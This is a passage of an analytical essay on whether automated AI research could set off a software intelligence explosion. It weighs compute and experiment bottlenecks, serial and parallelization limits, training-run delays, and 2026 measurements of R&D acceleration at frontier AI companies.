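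Such a shortage might not last. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance with a language model has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a thousandfold excess cost would disappear in one to three years. But part of the fall came from cheaper hardware, which would not help a company limited to the chips it already owned.

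### Experiments need chips too

The discussion so far has assumed that all of the hardware runs AI researchers, but their experiments need chips too. Better software lets the same hardware run more researchers, but it doesn't add chips for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this among the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

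Economists describe how well one input can make up for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose that wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. A company that wants to do the same research as cheaply as possible will use more computing and fewer people, and σ is the percentage by which the ratio of computing to people rises. Research effort F then depends on computing power for experiments, K, and on labour, L, as follows:

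F = (γK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of computing. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas case, K<sup>γ</sup>L<sup>1−γ</sup>. The next table starts from K = L = 1 with equal weights, then raises labour while holding computing fixed.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
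| 2 | 30 times | Unlimited |
| 1 | 10 times | Unlimited |
| 0.9 | 7.5 times | 512 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No increase | No increase |

Economists call labour and computing substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If they are complements, a given set of chips limits what researchers can do, however many there are.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what this means for the feedback loop. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when λ exceeds β, as in the simpler equation. If σ is exactly 1, λ has to be multiplied by labour's weight before it is compared with β, as Ho and Whitfill did. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough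 to set off an explosion.

Their condition concerns the long run, and recursive self-improvement may be complete before then. At σ = 0.9 the ceiling is 512 times the initial research effort, so research could accelerate greatly before the ceiling matters. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is only twice the initial effort.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. σ is high if a company uses much more computing per employee when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages. Staff numbers came from PitchBook, a business database, and wages from financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites. The price of computing was the rental price of the chips each company probably had.

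In the basic model, K is the computing power available for research. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, σ, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes the two strong substitutes. If so, a software intelligence explosion would be possible without new chips.

Their alternative model assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, so it measures K as the number of such experiments the company can run. This gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding near-frontier experiments achieves nothing.

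The two answers differ because the price of computing fell while training runs grew. A single operation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a larger share of their money on computing, as one would expect if computing could replace labour. But an experiment close to the size of the largest model became more expensive relative to wages, and companies still spent more on those experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them.

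If σ is zero, research effort stays constant on fixed hardware and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. With Chan and colleagues' β of 1.01 and their first doubling of 4.5 months, a thousandfold gain would take more than 500 years. With the same numbers, it took 15.5 months when experiments did not matter, so this assumption changes the result far more than any other choice in the model.

Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the alternative model, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the model fits the data almost perfectly. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge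 that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

The basic model has better data, but its estimate of σ is not very stable. A different way of calculating the price of computing lowered σ to 0.89, just below the dividing line, although the paper describes the results as qualitatively similar. Limiting the data to 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. If the basic model describes research correctly, adjusting for the size of training runs should not change its answer, but it does.

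### Could AI researchers get by with smaller experiments?

Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. If researchers can learn as much from a training run a thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments. A single improvement of this kind would raise the limit on research effort but not remove it. For acceleration to continue with σ below 1, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller experiments.

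Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, and that further research could make them better at it. AI researchers could also turn to approaches that need less computing power or to improvements that need no experiments. However, small training runs would have understated the value of the transformer.

In the alternative model, more efficient software doesn't increase the number of near-frontier experiments the company can run. If training becomes twice as efficient, an experiment of a given quality needs half as many chips, but the company's best model also improves by a factor of two, which raises the standard for a near-frontier experiment by the same factor.

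More chips would help, even with a low σ. In the basic model, ten times as much hardware for both thinking and experiments multiplies research effort by ten, whatever σ is, so the completion time falls in proportion to C<sup>−λ</sup>. A shortage of experiments makes better software less valuable but doesn't change the value of the starting hardware. The alternative model also requires that the extra chips not all go into a larger training run. If training runs also grow tenfold, the company can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

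### If the hardware grows along the way

A company can add hardware along the way. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on computing rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later. The table below repeats the illustrations from the growth equation, with λ set at 1, and adds what would happen if hardware doubled every year. It leaves out any limit from experiments.

| ε | Gain in software | Fixed hardware | Hardware doubling every year |
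|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | Thousandfold | 15.5 months | 11 months |
| 0 | Thousandfold | 45 months | 22 months |
| −0.39 | Thousandfold | 19 years | 3.8 years |
| −0.39 | Millionfold | 300 years | 7.7 years |

New hardware makes little difference to a fast process, which is nearly over before much of it arrives, but it speeds up a slow one considerably. With ε at −0.39, the doubling time levels off at a little under five months instead of continuing to lengthen. The starting compute also matters less in a long process, because a company that begins with a tenth of the hardware makes up the difference in about three years and four months.

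The quickest way to get more chips is to rent them. One commenter on *Counting AGIs* argues that a company with AI workers could outbid every other cloud customer, use the profits to rent more chips, and soon run its systems on most of the world's chips. Another replies that much of that computing power is under contract, and that the company would first have to wait for customers to pay for its AI workers.

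In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish a feedback loop in software from two in hardware, where AI designs better chips or helps to produce more of them. Either hardware loop could make the supply of hardware accelerate, so even the last column of the table could be too slow. But Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. A process that lasts a few months would therefore have to run almost entirely on the chips that existed when it began.

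## How much of the work must be done in sequence?

A company with ten times as many chips can do ten times as many calculations a day, but some calculations have to wait for the results of others. Suppose a research project consists of 1,000 tasks that each take an AI researcher one day. If the tasks are independent, 1,000 researchers can finish in a day, but if each task starts from the result of the one before, the project takes 1,000 days however many researchers there are. The only ways to finish such a project sooner are to make each task faster or to find a way to do it in fewer serial steps.

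The same problem arises in computing. A weather simulation can divide the map among thousands of processors, but they can't calculate the weather at noon until they have calculated it for 11:59. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that some problems are inherently serial, and that more parallel computation alone does not solve them.

### Amdahl's law

A rule from computer architecture, Amdahl's law, gives the overall gain when only part of a job speeds up. If a share f of the work becomes S times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

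overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies this to science. If AI makes 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole job goes only about 1.65 times as fast, because the other 60% still takes as long as before. If AI can accelerate 95% of the work, doing that part 100 times faster speeds up the whole job 17-fold, and doing it 1,000 times faster speeds it up 19.6-fold. Even infinitely fast AI could speed it up no more than 20-fold, because the remaining 5% would still take a twentieth of the original time.

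A 20-fold speed-up would still fit ten years of research into six months. The limit also depends on the 5% staying fixed, and Duraisamy calls his analysis simplistic partly because it assumes that bottlenecks don't change. Once the rest of the work goes 100 times faster, the original 5% would take up 84% of the total time, so AI researchers would have a strong reason to shorten it. If they halved it, the limit would double to 40.

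Amdahl's law is mathematically the same as the earlier formula for labour and computing with σ, the elasticity of substitution, set to 0.5. A company that can partly work around a slow task, for instance by choosing its experiments more carefully, would do better than the law predicts. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, another economist, Benjamin Jones, therefore treats the strength of bottlenecks as a separate quantity. In his model, how much AI accelerates a field depends on the strength of bottlenecks, the share of tasks that AI performs, and how productive it is at them.

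### Clock speed and thinking speed

AI could also finish a chain of steps sooner by thinking faster. One old argument is that it would think millions of times faster than people because chips switch millions of times faster than neurons. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second is 10 million times faster than a neuron firing 200 times a second. If thinking sped up by the same factor, an AI would do a year of human thought in about three seconds.

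The comparison ignores how much gets done in each step. A person who recognises a face in half a second has time for at most 100 firings in a row, but billions of neurons can work at once. A language model needs far more steps in a row. If it writes 100 tokens a second on chips that run at 2 billion cycles a second, each token takes 20 million cycles. In that time the chips have to fetch the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory, run the calculation through the model's layers one after another, and exchange results with other chips. They can't start on the next token until they finish this one, because each token depends on those before it.

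Measurements of real systems show a speed difference much smaller than a factor of 10 million. Chan and colleagues cite RE-Bench runs of up to eight hours in which models averaged 500,000 tokens, or at least 17 a second, including any time spent waiting for code to run. Epoch AI equates eight hours of human thought with 240,000 tokens, or about 8 a second. By this measure the models thought about twice as fast as people.

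They may also need more tokens than a person for the same result. GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software work that would take a person an hour. At 100 tokens a second, generating them takes between 17 minutes and 2.8 hours, so the model could be more than three times as fast as the person or almost three times as slow. Both sets of figures come from models of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be faster. But they are far below the 30-fold speed in the definitions of a superhuman coder and of ASARA.

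According to Chan and colleagues, the best AI systems can now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. These times measure the tasks' difficulty, because they are how long a person would need, not how long the AI takes. Working faster doesn't help an AI with tasks it can't do at all. Chan and colleagues say that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

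A company could make each copy of a model faster by spreading it over more chips, but it could then run fewer copies. This would help most with chains of pure reasoning, and much less when an AI researcher has to wait for an experiment.

### How many researchers can work at once?

The growth equation allows research to progress at any speed if there are enough researchers, even with λ below 1. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. His article, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, summarises his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

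His example is a robot factory that wants to produce robots faster. No matter how many of today's engineers join the project, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. Better tools could change that. With an accurate enough simulator of the production line, for example, the engineers could test many improvements at once.

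Trammell calls such tools and methods "parallelization technology". They help researchers divide up the work, coordinate it and put the results together. In his model, the research effort that counts is either the supply of researchers or the number that this technology can keep usefully busy, whichever is smaller. In the notation of the growth equation, this amounts to

dA/dt = c · A<sup>1−β</sup> · min(E, P)<sup>λ</sup>

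where E is the supply of research labour and P is the ceiling on how much of it can be useful at once. P can rise as technology improves, so the ceiling is not a permanent physical limit.

No company could have enough chips to try everything at the same time, so researchers have to choose what to try, and they choose better when they have seen earlier results. Trammell illustrates the number of possibilities with a model that has 10 trillion weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

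He sees two bottlenecks in more realistic AI research. The first is that training runs and experiments contain calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let more experiments run at once, but finishing each one sooner takes a technological advance such as faster chips. The second is coordination, since a million researchers are useful only if they can come up with different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

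The outcome then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the ceiling makes no difference. If it rises somewhat more slowly, progress still accelerates, but the explosion takes longer. If it rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, growth stays exponential, and automation may raise the growth rate once without further acceleration.

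Trammell has not measured how fast the ceiling rises, but Chan and colleagues' values for λ, β and the starting pace can show how much this matters. The table assumes that the ceiling limits research from the first day.

| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of software | Feedback exponent ε | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | 0.39 | 15.5 months |
| 74% | 0.11 | 31 months |
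| 65% | 0 | 45 months |
| 41% | −0.31 | 13 years |
| None | −1.01 | More than 500 years |

A fairly small shortfall is enough to double the completion time. The ceiling's height matters as well as its growth. If a company could run 20 million AI researchers but keep only 200,000 of them usefully busy, and λ were 0.5, progress would start ten times slower than the full workforce would allow.

The limit on how many researchers can work together might be much higher for AI than for people. New copies of a model can start with identical weights and the same background information, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore thinks automation may bring a large one-time jump in that limit. He adds that AI could also speed up research without adding researchers, for instance if the systems became more intelligent or if developers made their ways of thinking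 more varied. At present the copies tend to have the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes a less abrupt version of the same idea, in a note that credits Trammell. A growing population of AI researchers might do the most easily divided tasks first, leaving tasks that are harder and harder to divide. In the growth equation, λ would then fall as the workforce grew. With λ at 0.5, a 2,000-fold increase in the workforce made research 45 times faster. If λ dropped to 0.2 after the first hundredfold increase, the same 2,000-fold increase would make research only 18 times faster.

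Trammell's objection to unlimited parallel work is convincing. With λ at 1 and 20 million researchers, the unmodified equation gave a software doubling time of less than two hours. But his argument doesn't show the ceiling is low enough to matter. He thinks a lack of researchers usually held technology back more in the past than a lack of ways to organise them. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and he calls the speed at which the ceiling rises an important empirical question that "has barely been studied".

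He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. This would show at what point extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools move that point. Researchers could also check which past improvements to such a model work only on top of earlier ones. Those probably had to come in sequence, while the others could have come at the same time.

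### Why a fixed generation time rules out a singularity

The growth equation also assumes that each improvement immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. Ord points out that real feedback loops happen in rounds. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, the time the sound takes to travel back. People hardly notice such short steps, so an equation for smooth growth describes the noise well enough, but in AI research one round could take months or years.

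Ord replaces the smooth equation with one that moves forward one round at a time:

A<sub>n+1</sub> = A<sub>n</sub> + f(A<sub>n</sub>)

A<sub>n</sub> is the system's ability after n rounds, and f(A<sub>n</sub>) is what the next round adds. If f(A) is the square of A and improvement is continuous, ability reaches infinity at a finite date. If improvement happens in rounds, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, but each round still adds a finite amount. As long as every round takes at least some minimum time, such as three months, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, so ability is still finite then.

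A singularity requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, so the generation time has to fall quickly towards zero. Suppose the first round takes three months. If the second takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time still grows without limit. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take six months. Ord proves that a singularity requires both that the sum of all the generation times is finite and that the system's ability grows without limit. Even a system that improves enormously in each round won't reach a singularity if its generation times don't shrink fast enough.

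This allows growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord's example is a system that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the system would eventually outgrow any exponential, but its size would be finite at every date.

The smooth equation dA/dt = A · log(A) also describes such growth. Its solution is doubly exponential, meaning the logarithm of A grows exponentially. The equation could apply if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learned a little from one another. Only a narrow class of smooth equations produces growth between exponential growth and a singularity. Ord shows that when progress comes in rounds of fixed length, all growth faster than exponential falls between the two.

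The process can still be fast even if infinity is ruled out. In the example with squares, five rounds of three months each bring a gain of more than three millionfold in 15 months. The time needed to reach any finite goal depends on how many rounds it takes and how long they last.

The length of the rounds can matter a great deal. Ten rounds of three months take 30 months. If each round takes only 76% as long as the one before, ten rounds take 11.7 months, and even infinitely many would take no more than

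3 / (1 − 0.76) = 12.5 months

Chan and colleagues calculated the 76% for successive doublings of software quality, and nobody has shown that rounds of research would shorten at the same rate. At that rate, the tenth round would have to last about eight days, including the time to train the new system. If no round could take less than a month, the ten rounds would take just over 14 months, and each further round would add another month.

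### What a three-month delay does

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a similar result for the growth equation itself. They suppose that every improvement takes a fixed time D to reach the AI researchers, because the company first has to deploy it. The amount of research labour then depends on the software of some time ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the software of today:

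dA/dt = c · A(t)<sup>1−β</sup> · (k · A(t−D))<sup>λ</sup>

The equation becomes simpler with B = A<sup>β</sup>, which turns it into

dB/dt = C · B(t−D)<sup>r</sup>

where C is a constant. With D at three months, the speed at which B grows depends only on what B was three months earlier. What happens between months three and six follows entirely from what happened in the first three months, and so on. Each three-month period starts with finite values and adds a finite amount. So any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity for every value of r.

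If r is above 1, growth is still faster than exponential. Li and colleagues show that in the long run the logarithm of A doubles every D · ln 2 / ln r. If D, the delay, is three months and r is 1.386, the doubling takes about 6.4 months. A system that had become 100 times better than at the start would be 10,000 times better 6.4 months later, and 100 million times better after another 6.4 months.

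The process takes a while to reach this pattern, so the theorem doesn't directly give a completion time, but solving the equation numerically does. With the exponents and starting pace of Chan and colleagues, and the first AI researchers working unimproved for three months, a thousandfold gain takes about 33 months instead of 15.5, and a millionfold gain takes about 43 months instead of 16.6. The delay adds much more than three months because it slows every round of improvement. But the total is still far shorter than the centuries it would take if progress depended completely on near-frontier experiments.

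Li and colleagues note that their proof does not cover systems with an additional feedback channel that acts instantly. AI companies might have something close to one. If engineers found a way to run the existing model with half the computing power, they could double the number of copies of it doing research as soon as they installed the change, without a new training run. How much delays matter therefore depends on how much of the progress is subject to them.

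### Training runs

Training probably involves the longest wait. Chan and colleagues say that training runs can currently last three months or more and appear to be the most significant of the time-consuming processes. They know of no direct evidence on how much such processes would slow recursive self-improvement.

Training must be done partly in sequence because a model learns through a long series of updates to its weights, each starting from the weights the last one produced. More chips allow a model to learn from more examples in each update, but beyond some point this hardly reduces the number of updates it needs. If a run needs a million updates and each takes at least one second, the run lasts at least 11.6 days on any number of chips.

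Overlapping training runs does not remove the wait between one model and the next model it helps build. A company could start a new three-month run every month and so release a model every month, but on fixed hardware each run would get only a third of the chips. A model released in June could contribute only to runs that started after its release, and the first of those would finish in September.

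One reply is that companies can keep improving a model after its main training run, in rounds that can be much shorter. How much this helps depends on how far a single model can be improved. Ord considers an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and organises its work. Each round might take seconds, but he thinks it very unlikely that the gains would continue for long if the model itself stayed the same. If each new model needed a three-month training run and brought a fourfold gain, including all later improvements to it, a thousandfold gain would take five models and 15 months.

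A second reply is that training could become faster. Ord describes an analysis for Forethought by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) of AI systems that slightly improve the speed at which their successors can be trained and run. If every generation could do this, each would take less time than the last, and large enough improvements could lead to a singularity. Eth and Davidson don't suggest that such improvements could continue forever, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum, which would end this phase of the explosion.

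Companies also face a trade-off between shorter training runs and better models. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in half the time, a better model in the same time, or something in between. With Chan and colleagues' values, progress keeps its pace only if each doubling of training efficiency increases the effective workforce by at least 65%. A company that used just enough of each doubling to achieve this could use the rest to shorten its training runs by about 18%. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, a three-month run would take 13 days. For progress to accelerate, runs would have to shrink more slowly. More efficient ways of running models would ease the trade-off, since they increase the workforce without retraining.

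Ord's examples of feedback loops range in length from seconds for redesigning a scaffold, to months for designing a better main training run, to decades for developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. He thinks AI could shorten many of these loops considerably, but that each would probably reach its own minimum time between improvements.

If each round still improved the system by the same proportion, growth would accelerate for as long as the rounds kept getting shorter. It would then continue as a very fast exponential until the software approached its limits.

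## What do measurements show about the loop so far?

In the growth equation, doubling the initial pace of progress halves the completion time for any ε. At twice Chan and colleagues' starting pace, a thousandfold gain would take less than eight months instead of 15.5 months. With ε at −0.39, it would take about nine and a half years instead of 19.

That starting pace comes from years when AI systems did much less of the research than they do now, so the pace may already have risen.

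### Speed-ups and shares

A research speed-up is the pace of progress with AI's help divided by the pace the same people would manage on the same chips without it. Nobody can observe the unaided pace at a company where everyone uses AI, so estimates rely on surveys, trends over time, or counts of what AI does.

Counts of code output are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported two well-known figures: Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code going into production, and engineers shipped eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The Decoder remarked that the real gain in productivity was unclear.

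Suppose a researcher used to write one program a day, and Claude now writes four more that she wouldn't have bothered with. Claude writes 80% of the code, and the amount of code has risen fivefold, but if each extra program is worth a tenth of the original, she gets only 1.4 times as much done. For this reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. A comment on its blog similarly objects to any "fraction of work done by AIs", because having AIs changes what work a company does.

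Even a real gain in staff productivity speeds up research by a smaller factor, because experiments still need chips and time. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (the safety and testing document released with the model), Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, with a guess that progress would double if staff worked about five times faster. It also puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, at around eight times.

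If progress rises as a fixed power of staff speed, each view converts the fourfold uplift into a different research speed-up.

| Staff speed-up needed to double progress | Research speed-up from a fourfold uplift |
|---|---|
| 40 times (Anthropic) | 1.3 times |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project) | 1.6 times |
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | 1.8 times |

The fourfold figure is itself doubtful, because it comes from people judging their own productivity.

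### How much must a better model help?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Trammell, Whitfill and Wu, try to work out whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself. The paper is dated 15 September, but Chan and colleagues cite a version from July.

They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI systems being sufficient to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. This could begin before AI does all the research, or it could fail to begin even after AI does, if ideas become harder to find too quickly or some other input runs short.

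The calculation follows one pass through the loop. Better software produces a better model, the model adds to research effort, and that effort produces better software. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output that follows from a 1% change in its input. Progress accelerates if the product of the three elasticities is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure a model's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's data, ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better software has the same effect as more compute, so raising the score by one point takes software that is roughly 15% more efficient. They also assume that research effort and software efficiency both triple each year, which makes the return to research (r in the growth equation) equal to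 1.

They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining link, which is how much a better model adds to research effort. With the other two values fixed, each ECI point has to add at least 15% to meet the condition. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet it if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To see whether this is happening, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's survey suggests, it rose about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but seems to be strengthening.

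The gap between the observed 9% and the 15% threshold is uncertain because the threshold depends on r. Their table of evidence includes an estimate that software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, not threefold. With the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the observed 9%. The threshold could also be higher than 15%. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and software efficiency isn't keeping up, r is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

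The 9% is also an average over about 15 months. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain for those models would be about 19% per point, which is already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the figure has risen, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite an Anthropic test of research decisions in which Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Chan and colleagues accept their conclusion and add that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

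### What the companies count

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

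Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic worked out these figures from Slack messages and other internal records.

The rise is striking, but the index measures only who does the work. It would be the same whether a task that Claude leads takes a tenth of the time it used to or nearly as long. It also doesn't show whether the remaining 74% includes the decisions that the rest of the work depends on.

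OpenAI published the report *Research acceleration* the same month. According to Li and colleagues, by mid-August OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every day a person in its research organisation worked. Staff were also running more experiments and delegating more complex tasks. OpenAI said that extra computing power accounted for some of the change and that people still had to steer the work.

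Li and colleagues point out that an agent's running time is not equivalent to research labour. If a day of an agent's work were worth half a day of a researcher's, 3.1 agent-days per person would multiply the workforce by about 2.5. If it were worth a twentieth of a researcher's day, the workforce would grow by only about 15%.

### Has the pace doubled?

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose during 2026. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made the research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more.

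The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on internal data and staff interviews. The blogger thezvi reports the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

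Outsiders can't fully check this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. He noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

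The size of the increase depends on when it is assumed to have begun. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two of Anthropic's earlier calculations, made when Mythos Preview came out in April. If the trend changed at Opus 4.5, the rate of progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 ECI points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it changed at Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview, the rate rose by a factor of 4.28. Such a short period is weak evidence of a lasting trend, especially if Mythos Preview was just a much larger model, as leaked information suggested.

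Capabilities improve with both training compute and software, but g, the initial growth rate in the equation, covers only software, so a doubling in capability growth also doesn't mean that g doubled. At 15 points for each factor of ten, 15.5 points a year corresponds to an elevenfold yearly gain from the two combined, and 28.8 points to an 84-fold gain. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, software went from improving 2.4-fold a year to almost 19-fold, so its doublings came more than three times as often. If software instead kept its old pace, training compute would have had to grow about 35-fold a year. One unusually large model could produce that growth for a while, but a company could hardly sustain it.

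A faster trend also doesn't have to come from AI doing research. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more use of reinforcement learning. A new method can therefore nearly double the pace without any recursive feedback. But METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the recent increase is in addition to almost all of the earlier one.

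### The case for doubt

In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was, and interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He had also converted Mythos Preview's score to the public ECI scale and found a less impressive jump. However, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that his graph seems to contain at least one error.

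The pace of research can stay nearly steady even as AI automates more of the work. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26% of the work ten times faster and nothing else changed, research as a whole would go 1.3 times as fast. At 90%, it would go 5.3 times as fast. Most of the gain comes once the share is high, so a flat trend while the share is low is weak evidence against a large speed-up later. But the same pattern would appear if AI were mostly taking over work of little value, so it isn't evidence that a speed-up is coming.

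METR's assessment, published after Naam wrote, is harder to reconcile with a steady pace. As thezvi concedes, someone looking only at public models could still see an unchanged trend apart from one jump at Mythos Preview. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes the faster pace look more lasting, but outside investigators have so far measured it at only one company.

### Which parameters the measurements constrain

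These figures are most informative about g. If software at the leading companies now improves about twice as fast as Chan and colleagues assumed, the process would start faster and every duration calculated from their pace would halve. Full automation should raise the pace further, unless ideas have become much harder to find by then. A doubling is at the bottom of the 2-to-32-times range that Davidson and Houlden assume for the arrival of ASARA.

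The evidence on ε is much weaker. One speed-up at one time doesn't show whether later ones will be larger or smaller, and a real acceleration may be temporary, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For example, if two training processes each use half of the compute and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, by Amdahl's law. Some improvements also have a natural limit: low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its use of the chip.

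Acceleration takes time to detect even in ideal conditions. Li and colleagues derive how many improvements an observer must see to tell an accelerating process from a steady one, given its starting rate and the amount of acceleration to look for. With Chan and colleagues' exponents and improvements of 10% each, it takes about 29 to keep the chance of mistaking either process for the other to 5%. At their starting pace, these would take about 11 months, and the accelerating process would reach the singularity after about 17 months. Real observers see occasional model releases instead of every improvement, so they would probably need longer.

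The company figures don't measure σ (the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing), Trammell's ceiling on how many researchers can work at once, or how far training runs could shorten. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would improve estimates of r. To measure σ, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

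## What distributions do the quantitative models give?

The companies' figures don't determine most of the inputs, so modellers choose a range for each one and calculate the resulting durations. Tom Davidson and the *AI 2027* team have each done this twice, and both estimated weaker feedback the second time.

### From 20% to 100% of tasks

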